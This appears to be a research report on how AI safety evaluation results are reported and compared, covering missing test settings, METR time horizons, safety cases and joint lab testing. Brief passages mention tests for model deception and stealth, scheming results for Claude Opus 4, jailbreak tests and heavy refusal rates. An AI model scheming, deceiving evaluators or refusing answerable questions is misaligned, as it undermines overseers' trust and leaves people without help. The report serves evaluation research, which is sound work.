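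The missing tests in the half-empty rows are a different problem from underreported settings, and probably a worse one. A developer that publishes no safety tests has no settings to omit, so an audit of missing settings would find nothing wrong. The developers in the top rows publish dozens of tests and have many more chances to omit a setting. Comparing companies by their number of omissions would therefore favor the ones that publish least.

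Google's model card gave no method for its deception tests, which measure whether a model can act stealthily or recognise its own situation, but the researchers had described the method in a separate paper. An auditor who read only the card would wrongly count those settings as missing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies that build large AI models on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023.

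The 17-point drop in the average score overstates how much companies changed. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team made several existing ones stricter. The edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The published averages imply that the other nine companies averaged about 49, so adding these four accounts for roughly half of the drop.

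Scores also depend on how the team gathered information. In 2024 companies submitted their own reports, which included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 the team had to collect the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company that stops submitting can lose points even if its public documents have not changed. Falls of 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic and 6 for Google may therefore mean very little. Meta was scored in all three editions, and its fall from 60 to 31, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports, is too large to dismiss so easily.

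Most of the indicators concern other matters, such as training data, energy use and the effects of a model after release, so the average is a poor measure of how well companies report test settings. Wan and colleagues also found that companies tended to run and disclose many tests of their main models, but often explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for others to reproduce the results. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

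Wan and colleagues also noticed that the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one.

### What a hundred thousand public scores leave out

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards software gathers scores from leaderboards, the logs of common harnesses and volunteers. By June 2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Grouping these results by model, benchmark and metric (the scoring rule, such as accuracy) gives 50,461 combinations.

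| Finding | Figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one minimal setting missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Token limit missing | 95.6% | the same combinations |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% | the same combinations |
| Minimal settings filled in, developer's own results | 0.0% | 180 model-benchmark pairs that developers and outsiders both reported |
| Minimal settings filled in, outsiders' results | 16.6% | the same 180 pairs |
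| Only one reporter | 98.2% | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| Reporters' scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 7.2% | about 900 pairs with more than one reporter |
| Reporters' scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups in which several organisations gave a score |

The 96.5% figure rests on a standard that is lenient in one respect. For an ordinary test, Reuel and colleagues require only the temperature and the token limit, so an entry can pass without the prompt, the few-shot examples, the extraction rule or the reasoning effort. Entries for agent tests must also state the harness, the plan for the run and its limits, and no agent entry stated the plan or the limits.

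The figure can overstate underreporting because it measures what reached the collection, not what the evaluators wrote. One example record comes from Writer, a company that tested the open model Kimi K2 Thinking on difficult science questions. The record lists the harness and its version, the dataset, the metric, the time of the run and a score of 84.3%, but its section for generation settings is empty. Writer may have published the temperature somewhere else, and the record would not show it. Another example lists the version of HELM that produced a GPT-4o score as "unknown", although HELM's code is public.

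Some settings are also missing because evaluators had no value to report. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 202 lack the temperature, the token limit or both. But GPT-5 models don't let users set the temperature, so omitting it hides nothing that could have changed the score.

The comparison between developers and outsiders has a similar weakness. Many outside results enter the collection through programs that convert a harness's log, which can include the temperature automatically. A developer's score may well have come from a blog post or from a table copied without its footnotes. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 0.0% and 16.6%, but outsiders still filled in only about a sixth of two very simple fields.

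The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues look for, or three of 28 fields, mainly because most benchmarks have no matching description in the separate collection that supplies much of this information. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description score 93% and the others 11%. The median is therefore a poor measure of how well people document benchmarks.

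The more useful finding is that 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark have scores from only one organisation. For these pairs, there is no second score that could expose an undisclosed setting. Matching errors may inflate the share somewhat. The program that recognises different names for the same thing was right for 98.3% of a sample of model names but only 77.4% of benchmark names. If it treats two spellings of one benchmark as two benchmarks, it will count a pair with two reporters as two pairs with one reporter each.

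The percentages in the last two rows of the table differ so much because they have different denominators. About 900 pairs have more than one reporter, and in 7.2% of them, or about 65, the scores differ by more than the threshold on at least one metric. But reporters often use different metrics. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, HELM reports "COT correct", which the software is designed to keep separate from plain accuracy. Only 181 groups contain scores from several organisations on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differ by more than the threshold.

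Therefore, at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs had scores to compare, so at least four fifths could never have counted as divergent. The 51.9% figure is a better measure of how often two published scores for the same thing disagree, though it rests on a small sample. It also treats all differences alike. A difference of two questions on a 30-question test exceeds the 5% threshold, so chance alone will produce some of the disagreements on short tests.

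Some of the disagreements are large. Three organisations tested GPT-5 on 500 mathematics problems, and their scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Differences in reasoning effort could explain much of that range, but this can't be confirmed from the entries. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released several Llama 3.2 models, from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. If they did, the 41-point gap comes from an imprecise model name, either in the original sources or in the collection.

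Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results in this data come from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. The low safety figure probably reflects which results get into the collection rather than good reporting. Outsiders can run public safety benchmarks on any available model, but not a developer's private tests, which seldom appear on a leaderboard.

### Why developers withhold settings, and what they could do instead

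Developers keep details of safety tests private mainly because publishing them could help people misuse a model, let test questions leak into training data, or reveal commercially valuable work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold some evaluation details. A detailed account of a biological test can contain dangerous information and can draw attention to a danger that few people had thought of. The forum therefore proposes three levels of disclosure. The public gets the broad method, the models tested, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted experts and government agencies also get the full threat models and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses in a model, private test questions and details of training data stay with the developer and the few others who need them to make decisions.

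Under this scheme, developers share elicitation details with trusted experts but not with the public. According to a footnote, many experts wanted to publish these details, but the forum could not reach a consensus. The footnote suggests that developers could publish something less specific, such as how many hours they spent improving the model's performance or whether they gave it tools.

The forum published the scheme on 18 March 2025, about a month before the first of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined, and all three developers belong to the forum. The missing elicitation details were therefore in line with what the industry had agreed to share. Under the forum's public level, however, a benchmark report should include one example question, with hazardous parts such as the name of the virus removed, and none of the three reports had one. OpenAI had already published redacted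 examples in an earlier study of biological threats, so the method was available.

Leaking a whole test is a reasonable worry, because a model that trained on the questions may score well from memory. Reed and colleagues reply that a single example gives away very little. One question from Anthropic's set of 33 would expose 3% of the test, and Anthropic could print one it did not plan to use again.

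Redaction works less well for commercial secrets, because the valuable part may be the prompting method itself. McCaslin and colleagues instead propose attestation, in which the developer gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the model report. The statement could confirm, for example, that the elicitation followed good practice. Attestation would also work for details withheld over misuse concerns, and Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share such information with government institutes.

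How much an outside attestation can establish depends on the evaluator's access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information. They propose describing access on three levels, ranging from evaluators who can only send prompts and have almost no background information to those who can inspect the model's internals and have comprehensive information. An evaluator at the lowest level could confirm a score but would have little basis for judging how well the developer had elicited the model's abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, arguing that outside auditors should verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information.

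Even a good attestation would not let readers compare two developers' scores, because a statement that each company followed good practice does not show whether they used the same scaffold or number of attempts. An institute that had seen both companies' settings could tell readers whether they matched, but only if both companies allowed it.

The forum's brief also mentions an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and readers need to be able to check the claim. When a model is found to be dangerous, researchers may keep most of the details private. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its alert threshold for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. By that argument, its report should have been the most open of the three, but its best-described tests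 met only 5 of 19 criteria.

None of the three reasons explains many of the missing details. Publishing the number of runs, a dated snapshot or the temperature would not normally help anyone build a weapon or expose a test question. The developers also gave some of these details for one test and left them out for the next. McCaslin and colleagues point to a more ordinary cause, which is that several teams write these reports under intense pressure to meet a release date. The forum says that developers should report their methods in full for public benchmarks, at least in biology.

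## When can two published safety results be compared?

Suppose one developer reports that its model scored 71% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and another reports 58% for its own model on the same test. The 13-point gap can come from a difference in what the models know, different evaluation settings, or chance. Most readers care only about the difference in knowledge, but all three can affect the published scores.

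### Splitting the gap into three parts

Call the models A and B, and call the first developer's configuration 1 and the second's configuration 2. Let T(A, 1) be the score that A would average over many runs of configuration 1 on a large supply of similar questions. Then

gap = [T(A, 1) − T(B, 1)] + [T(B, 1) − T(B, 2)] + noise

The first bracket is the model effect, the difference between the models' scores under the same settings. The second is the configuration effect, the change in B's score when only the settings change. T(B, 1), the score B would have got in the first developer's test, appears in both brackets and cancels out. Neither developer measured it, so readers cannot tell from the two published scores how much of the gap comes from each effect.

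Readers can still put limits on the model effect. If the configuration effect is at most s and the noise at most m, in either direction, the model effect lies between gap − s − m and gap + s + m. When the gap is larger than s + m, the whole range is above zero, so A is the better model under configuration 1. When the gap is smaller, the range includes zero and either model could be better.

For two tests with n questions each, on which the models score a and b, the usual 95% margin for noise is

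m = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

With 400 questions, the scores of 71% and 58% have a margin of 6.6 pp. The table applies the rule to three invented situations.

| What readers know about the settings | s | s + m | Range for the model effect | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers used the same ones | 0 | 6.6 | 6.4 to 19.6 | A |
| They differ in one setting worth up to 5 pp | 5 | 11.6 | 1.4 to 24.6 | A |
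| One developer left out a setting worth up to 10 pp | 10 | 16.6 | −3.6 to 29.6 | Unknown |

The formula for m usually overstates the noise when both models answered the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Choosing s requires judgement. A few points may be enough when two large reasoning models received differently worded prompts, but a missing extraction rule or an unknown answer format can require 20 or more. Assuming that s is zero is rarely safe, since about half of the public scores that several organisations reported for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale. If s also covers how much A's score could change between the configurations, the conclusion holds under configuration 2 as well.

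One way to measure s is to have several teams test the same model, so that the model effect is zero by definition. In Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, all three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two used the same examples. Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

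The teams could not explain the difference from their written records of their choices alone, so they had to share their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had used different token limits and different rules for reading the answers. After they aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the largest gap between the institutes fell from 6.5 points to 1.6. Before this, if two of these institutes had tested different models, they could not have trusted a 5-point lead for one of them.

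### Why subtracting a fixed amount does not work

If one developer's settings lower its model's score by 15 points, a reader can adjust for this by adding 15 points to that score or subtracting 15 from the other model's, but only if the settings change both models' scores equally. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, show how badly this adjustment can fail.

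OpenAI tested its models o3 and o1 in a format where the model picks one correct option. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to find every correct option. Reed and colleagues set the results side by side:

| Model | Pick one correct option | Find all correct options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 44% | −15 pp |
| o1 | 59% | 35% | −24 pp |

The two models tie in OpenAI's format, and o3 leads by 9 points in SecureBio's. A reader who compared o3's SecureBio score with o1's OpenAI score would conclude that o1 was 15 points better. Swapping the sources would put o3 ahead by 24 points. Subtracting the 15 points that o3 lost in SecureBio's format from o1's OpenAI score would give 44%, another tie, but o1 scored 35% in that format.

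Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so it could no longer separate the models. The harder format can also enlarge a small difference. Suppose every question had five options and a model judged each one independently. A model that judged 85% of the options correctly would get 44% of the questions completely right (0.85⁵), while one that judged 81% correctly would get 35%. A four-point difference per option would become a nine-point difference per question. Neither format gives the single true size of the difference between two models, though the harder one is better at detecting a difference.

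The 15 and 24 points are not due to the answer format alone. OpenAI used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions. Another organisation ran the second test, and other settings may have differed too. The comparisons within each column do not have this problem.

Whether the 9-point lead is meaningful also depends on the number of questions. SecureBio describes the benchmark as having 322, which gives a margin m of 7.5 pp, slightly less than the lead. A developer may use fewer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full benchmark of 279 questions, but the Beam team tested its model only on the 107 that don't need images. With 107 questions the margin would be 13 pp, so a 9-point lead could easily be luck. The Beam team warns readers not to treat its result as a score on the complete test. Without that warning, "VCT" alone in a table could refer to either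 answer format and to at least three different sets of questions.

Other studies found similar differences between models. Gringras found that under the same map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic and Llama 4 Maverick less so. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two openly released models, E and F, on hacking puzzles in a later exercise by the network of AI safety institutes, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Model E did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F's results hardly changed. The list of key findings at the end of the publication swaps the two models, but the detailed analysis twice gives the version reported here.

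Seah and colleagues trace the difference to two other settings. They ran Model E with top-p at 1 and no top-k limit, so it could pick very unlikely tokens at high temperatures. Model F had a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, which removed most of those tokens at any temperature. A temperature of 1.0 therefore had a different effect on each model, and readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only the temperature.

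### Ranking models

Ranking is the easiest of the three main uses of a safety score, because it depends only on the sign of the difference between the models' scores. The results for Models E and F include one ranking that holds when the settings differ and one that doesn't. The institutes ran both models on two sets of puzzles, Intercode and Cybench, ten times per condition. They used a baseline prompt, one that asked for explicit reasoning, and one that added a worked example.

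On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5%, 62.0% and 62.8% with the three prompts, and Model F scored 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8%. E's worst result is 5.5 points above F's best, so if one paper had tested E and another F, readers would have ranked the models correctly whichever of the three prompts each paper used. The standard deviation between attempts was as high as 5.5 points, but averaging ten attempts reduces it to less than 2.

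Cybench was much harder for both models. E scored between 9.0% and 10.5%, and F scored 8.2% with the baseline prompt. E's worst result is only 0.8 points above F's baseline, which is less than the noise. When Seah and colleagues combined all the results in one statistical model, E did better overall, but the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly.

A ranking can also depend on which prompts each model completed. In Sarkar's consistency test of eight models, one version of MiniMax's M2 scored 0.96 out of 1 and a later version scored 0.70. But he had usable results on only three prompts for the first version and six for the second. Both versions scored 1 on the two prompts they had in common, so the gap came entirely from prompts that only one of them had completed.

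Sarkar then checked the whole ranking by repeatedly drawing random sets of prompts from the ones he had used and ranking the models again on each set. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the draws, and the second-worst kept its place in 86%. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. Many safety comparisons are about which model is worst, so a ranking like this can still be useful, but it is a poor basis for choosing between the top two.

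### Showing that a model is below a danger threshold

Developers also use test scores to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous. To do this, they compare one score with a fixed threshold. Settings matter differently here because a malicious user can choose better ones than the evaluator did. The relevant score is the model's best across all the settings such a person might try. Any single test gives a score at or below that best, apart from noise and marking errors.

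High and low scores are therefore not equally informative. If a model scores above the threshold with a careless prompt, a better prompt will not make it safe, so readers need to know little about the elicitation. A score below the threshold supports the developer's claim only if

score + m + e < threshold

where e is the most that stronger elicitation could plausibly add. If the developer does not describe its elicitation, readers cannot estimate e.

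The institutes' pilot gives an idea of how large e can be, even on a harmless test. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK gave Llama-3.1 405B basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt, and got 82.7. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of right answers it found. If SQuAD 2.0 had measured a dangerous ability and the danger threshold had been 80, only the US would have judged the model dangerous.

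An evaluator can weaken a test without meaning to. Seah and colleagues found that their models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of failed tasks. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the success rates. A low token limit can also weaken a test, but in this case doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used up its limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. The institutes recommend finding, before the main test, the point where more tokens stop helping, since a more capable model might make better use of them.

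The number of attempts matters for the same reason. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. An attacker may need only one success, and Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises could count the tasks a model solves at least once.

On ordinary benchmarks, developers have a commercial reason to draw out a model's best performance, because a high score helps sell the model. On a test of dangerous abilities, a high score can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so the incentive weakens or reverses. Even a team acting in good faith will report a lower score if it stops improving its prompts once the score looks reassuringly low than if it keeps going.

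When a threshold is based on human performance, the conditions under which people took the test also affect the comparison. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the virology test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. SecureBio notes that experts often answered only some of the questions. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts who took the test in a harder format than the model did, which made the model look more dangerous. That is the safer mistake here, because testing the model in the harder format and the experts in the easier one could make a model with expert knowledge look harmless.

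### Tracking a trend

Measuring a trend requires keeping the evaluation configuration the same for years, which is seldom possible because tasks become too easy for newer models and software goes out of date. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a good case to study because METR published both the old and the new values when it changed its method.

METR announced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that it had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute had developed. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table shows six of these models, with time horizons in minutes.

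| Model | Old method | New method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version, 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version, 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 4 hours 49 minutes under the old method to 5 hours 20 minutes under the new one, though the model had not changed. Horizons fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, so no single conversion factor links the two columns. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times that of the later GPT-4 under the old method and 89 times under the new one. Dividing the new figure for Claude Opus 4.5 by the old one for GPT-4 would give 38. The change in method also made progress look faster, as the estimated time for the horizon to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

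METR also tried to separate the effects of the new tasks and the new harness by running five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes when only the harness changed. The rise from 270 to the final 320 came mostly from the tasks. The harness seemed to affect other models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3 fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, though, o3 scored 116 minutes in the old harness and 119 in the new one. Some of these differences are probably noise, and METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation.

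These estimates all have wide confidence intervals, such as 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 under the new method. Each interval shows how much the estimate might change with a completely new set of tasks. Two models that METR ran on the same tasks share much of that uncertainty, so their intervals can overlap widely even when one model is clearly better. In a note METR published the same month, one of the main researchers behind the measure complained that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

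### A correction to the arithmetic

On 3 March 2026 METR changed its numbers again, this time without running any model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the program that turned successes and failures into a time horizon contained a mistake. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

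chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program had a penalty that pulled β towards zero, which made every curve a little too flat.

The penalty's effect on h depends on how strong the model is. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks. If β is 1, its curve reaches 50% at 4 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve to a β of 0.9 and it still passes through the same 80% point, it reaches 50% at about 4.7 hours. For a weak model that solves 20% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers the 50% point from 15 minutes to about 13. Removing the penalty therefore lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

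Comparing METR's figures from before and after the correction can be misleading. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, 320 minutes, predates the correction. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes), includes the correction and is 2.2 times as long. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the ratio would be 2.8. Both figures were METR's honest estimates when it published them.

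Other reasonable choices would also change the figures. METR estimates that alternative curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, although it made little difference for most models. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at them.

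METR's 50% time horizon can fall when a model's results improve. In one check, METR took Opus 4.6's real results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. So when the horizons of two strong models differ by a few hours, the model with the longer horizon may be the weaker one, even if METR ran both identically.

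METR lists such changes on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes its current estimates. The list includes a May 2026 warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. But one of the page's answers to common questions still gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old method, while the January table gives 3 hours 34 minutes.

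METR also varies the settings between models on purpose. It tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks the scaffold that suits it, which may be a general one or the developer's own coding tool. This is a sensible way to find out how much each model can do, but the resulting trend reflects both the models and the scaffolds available at the time. Another break is likely, because METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

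### Running the old model again

When evaluation settings change partway through a series of results, the best repair is to run the old model under the new settings. A developer that has published T(A, 1) for an old model A and wants to compare it with a new model B under configuration 2 needs to measure T(A, 2). The difference between T(B, 2) and T(A, 2) is a model effect plus noise, so the reader doesn't need to guess s. METR's 14 re-estimated models allow this kind of comparison.

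The repair works only while the old model is available. METR did not re-run the other 19 models because some were no longer public, some needed large changes to the scaffold before they could use its tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. It tested two models on the new tasks just before they were withdrawn, but only in the old harness. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old values and joined them to the new series. The combined series still gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but its first three points come from a different set of tasks.

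If a model has not been re-run, readers have to estimate its new score from the models that METR tested twice. Grok 4, which was not among those 14, had a horizon of 109 minutes under the old method, ahead of o3's 94. The recent models in METR's comparison, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, rose by 7% to 55%. If Grok 4 rose by a similar amount, its new horizon would be 117 to 169 minutes. o3's new horizon is 121 minutes, so the order of the two is unknown even before accounting for confidence intervals.

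An evaluator can also run the new model under the old configuration. Evaluators can do this without the old model, which they usually can't store, as long as they have kept the old tasks, prompts and harness. But the old test may be too easy for the new model. METR's original set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so it would be of little use for measuring a model that succeeds at most of them.

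Providers can withdraw models within months. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's ranking were gone within ten weeks of his measurements, and OpenAI now heads the o3 system card with a notice that the system is no longer in production. Once nobody can run o3 and o1, nobody can determine how much of their 15-point and 24-point drops on the virology test came from the answer format and how much from the changed questions. If the testers saved the replies, someone could still compare the two models on the questions both versions share. That would remove the effect of the changed questions but not the effects of the format and the prompts.

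### Safety cases that reuse an earlier model's results

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Operators of railways and nuclear plants write them for regulators. For an AI model, a common argument would be that it lacks the ability to cause a certain kind of harm. Full tests of such abilities are slow and expensive, so a developer with a new model may want to rely on tests of the previous one.

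The argument would have three steps:

1. The developer tested the old model thoroughly and found it below the danger threshold.
2. On a quicker test, the new model scores no higher than the old one.
3. So the new model is below the threshold too.

The second step compares two scores, so it has all the problems described above. On the virology test, o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option. It would have been wrong to conclude from this tie that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1, and that o1's test results could therefore be applied to o3, because o3 scored 9 points higher in the harder format. The error would have been possible even if OpenAI and SecureBio had each reported every setting, because the easier format could no longer detect the difference.

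A second problem can arise when a developer tests a new model with the prompts, temperature and scaffold it tuned for the old one. This is fair for many comparisons, but the new model may need different settings to show what it can do. The same configuration can therefore elicit the old model's capabilities well and the new model's poorly, an error that favours the developer's conclusion. Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to try a range of settings on a few typical tasks for each model before the full test.

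The old model may also have behaved well because it was less capable. Seah and colleagues tested two other models, A and B, for whether they would carry out fraud or leak private information, in English and eight other languages. Model B's pass rate on the information-leak tests was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results doubts that the model was more careful. They saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and in many cases the models started a harmful task but could not finish it. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A safety case that applied the old pass rate to a newer model would therefore rely on a limitation that the newer model may not have.

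A forecast in a safety case can have the same weaknesses. Suppose a developer argues that it need not repeat a full test for a year because the danger threshold is six times the current time horizon. The trend reaches that threshold in about 14 months with METR's old doubling time of 165 days, but in about 11 months with the new one of 131 days. The argument then fails because METR changed its tasks, even though there is no new evidence about the developer's model.

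Combining many tests into one safety score does not solve these problems. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from his four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with a range from 0 to 0.88. He concludes that the combined score cannot support a decision on whether to release a model.

Earlier results can still be useful. If the developer can still run the old model, it can test both models under the new settings and, in the second step, replace the old score with the new one. A large enough gap in the right direction can also support the argument. If the new model scores 30 points below the old one on a test that neither has saturated, differences in elicitation are less likely to reverse the result. If the developer can no longer run the old model and the scores are close, it has to test the new model against the threshold from scratch.

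### What happens when one party tests everyone's models

Much of the effect of differing settings disappears when one organisation runs all the models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on both companies' public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Both also switched off some of the filters outside their models so that the tests could run.

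Neither company claimed to make a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, gave the same reasons for not prioritising precise numbers. They had to leave out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the programming interface that their tools supported best. They also dropped tests that need access to a model's private reasoning.

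In Anthropic's main test, one Claude model played a user and probed the tested model in about 1,250 long conversations, and another Claude model graded them. Bowman and colleagues call the absolute scores "not meaningful" because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but add that clear differences between models' scores generally reflect real differences in behaviour. This fits the decomposition, since the choice of prompts affects every model's score and much of that effect cancels when one party compares models on the same prompts. The effect doesn't cancel when a reader compares a score from this test with one from elsewhere.

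Giving every model the same prompts does not fully cancel the prompts' effect on a comparison, because a prompt can be harder for one model than another. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that human testers had designed to make a model break its standing instructions. Every model received the same conversations, but the testers had found them by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the comparison favoured the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than o3, and OpenAI says this was to be expected, since other models may have weaknesses that the test did not cover.

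The grader also affected a result. On one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Anthropic's grader was Claude Opus 4, which was also one of the models under test. Bowman and colleagues hid the models' names from it, except where a model identified itself, but this did not hide their writing styles.

The results from the two halves of the exercise can't be directly combined either. OpenAI ran the Claude models with reasoning in most cases, while Anthropic ran them without it in its conversation test. The setting mattered because OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without on a set of tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of its own goals. The name "Claude Opus 4" therefore refers to different configurations in the two companies' charts.

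Refusals also complicate the comparison. On OpenAI's hallucination tests, which count made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. A model that declines most questions can make few errors overall and still be inaccurate on the questions it answers. Accuracy on answered questions isn't a clean comparison either, because each model's refusals determine which questions are counted. SecureBio's biology results have the same problem where they score models only on the questions they did not refuse, as they do for some models. A reader needs the refusal rate as well as the accuracy.

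Partners in joint testing sometimes run different tests. When the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, NIST, the American standards agency, described their work as "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work lets two institutes cover more risks in a short period of access, but it leaves no second score to check each result against. In the pilot on Llama-3.1 405B, by contrast, institutes ran the same tests, using three public benchmarks already considered easy. Comparing one institute's results with those of two others that had run the same test revealed a fault in how it read the model's answers.

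## Which settings should a report state, and do reporting standards ask for them?

A report should state about ten settings, listed in the table below, so that readers can rerun a question-based test or compare its score with another. For tests of agents, the report should also state the scaffold and its limits. Several groups have published reporting standards, but most name only some of the ten settings.

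### Four standards, ten settings

The table compares four standards. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), is a checklist for chemical and biological tests. ReproEvalCard, by Pattnayak and Bhatia, is a ten-field form for pipelines that combine a model with other tools. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, is software that checks records written in Every Eval Ever, a shared data format for test runs. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a guidance post from ISED, the Canadian ministry responsible for industry and science.

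The entries follow each standard's list of what to report. For Evaluation Cards, they show the settings that the software mainly uses to assess whether a result is reproducible.

| Setting | STREAM | ReproEvalCard | Evaluation Cards | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Under "elicitation techniques" | Templates or instructions | Prompt template | System and user prompts |
| Few-shot examples | Under "elicitation techniques" | Under prompts | Under prompt template | Under prompts |
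| Answer extraction | Scoring details that could affect results | Under "scoring procedure" | Not checked | Equation or code for the measure |
| LLM judge | Model, changes made to it, process, validation | Model, version, prompt, decision procedure | Not checked | Version and prompt |
| Snapshot | Exact version | Version | Standardised model name | Version |
| Reasoning mode | Under "elicitation techniques" | Not named | Named | Under "any other settings" |
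| Decoding | Under "elicitation techniques" | Named | Temperature, top-p, token limit | Temperature |
| Number of runs | Named | Named, with seeds | Not checked | Not named, but asks for confidence intervals |
| Active safeguards | Named | Not named | Not checked | Under "any other settings" |
| Date of the tests | Not named | Not named | In the underlying record | Not named |
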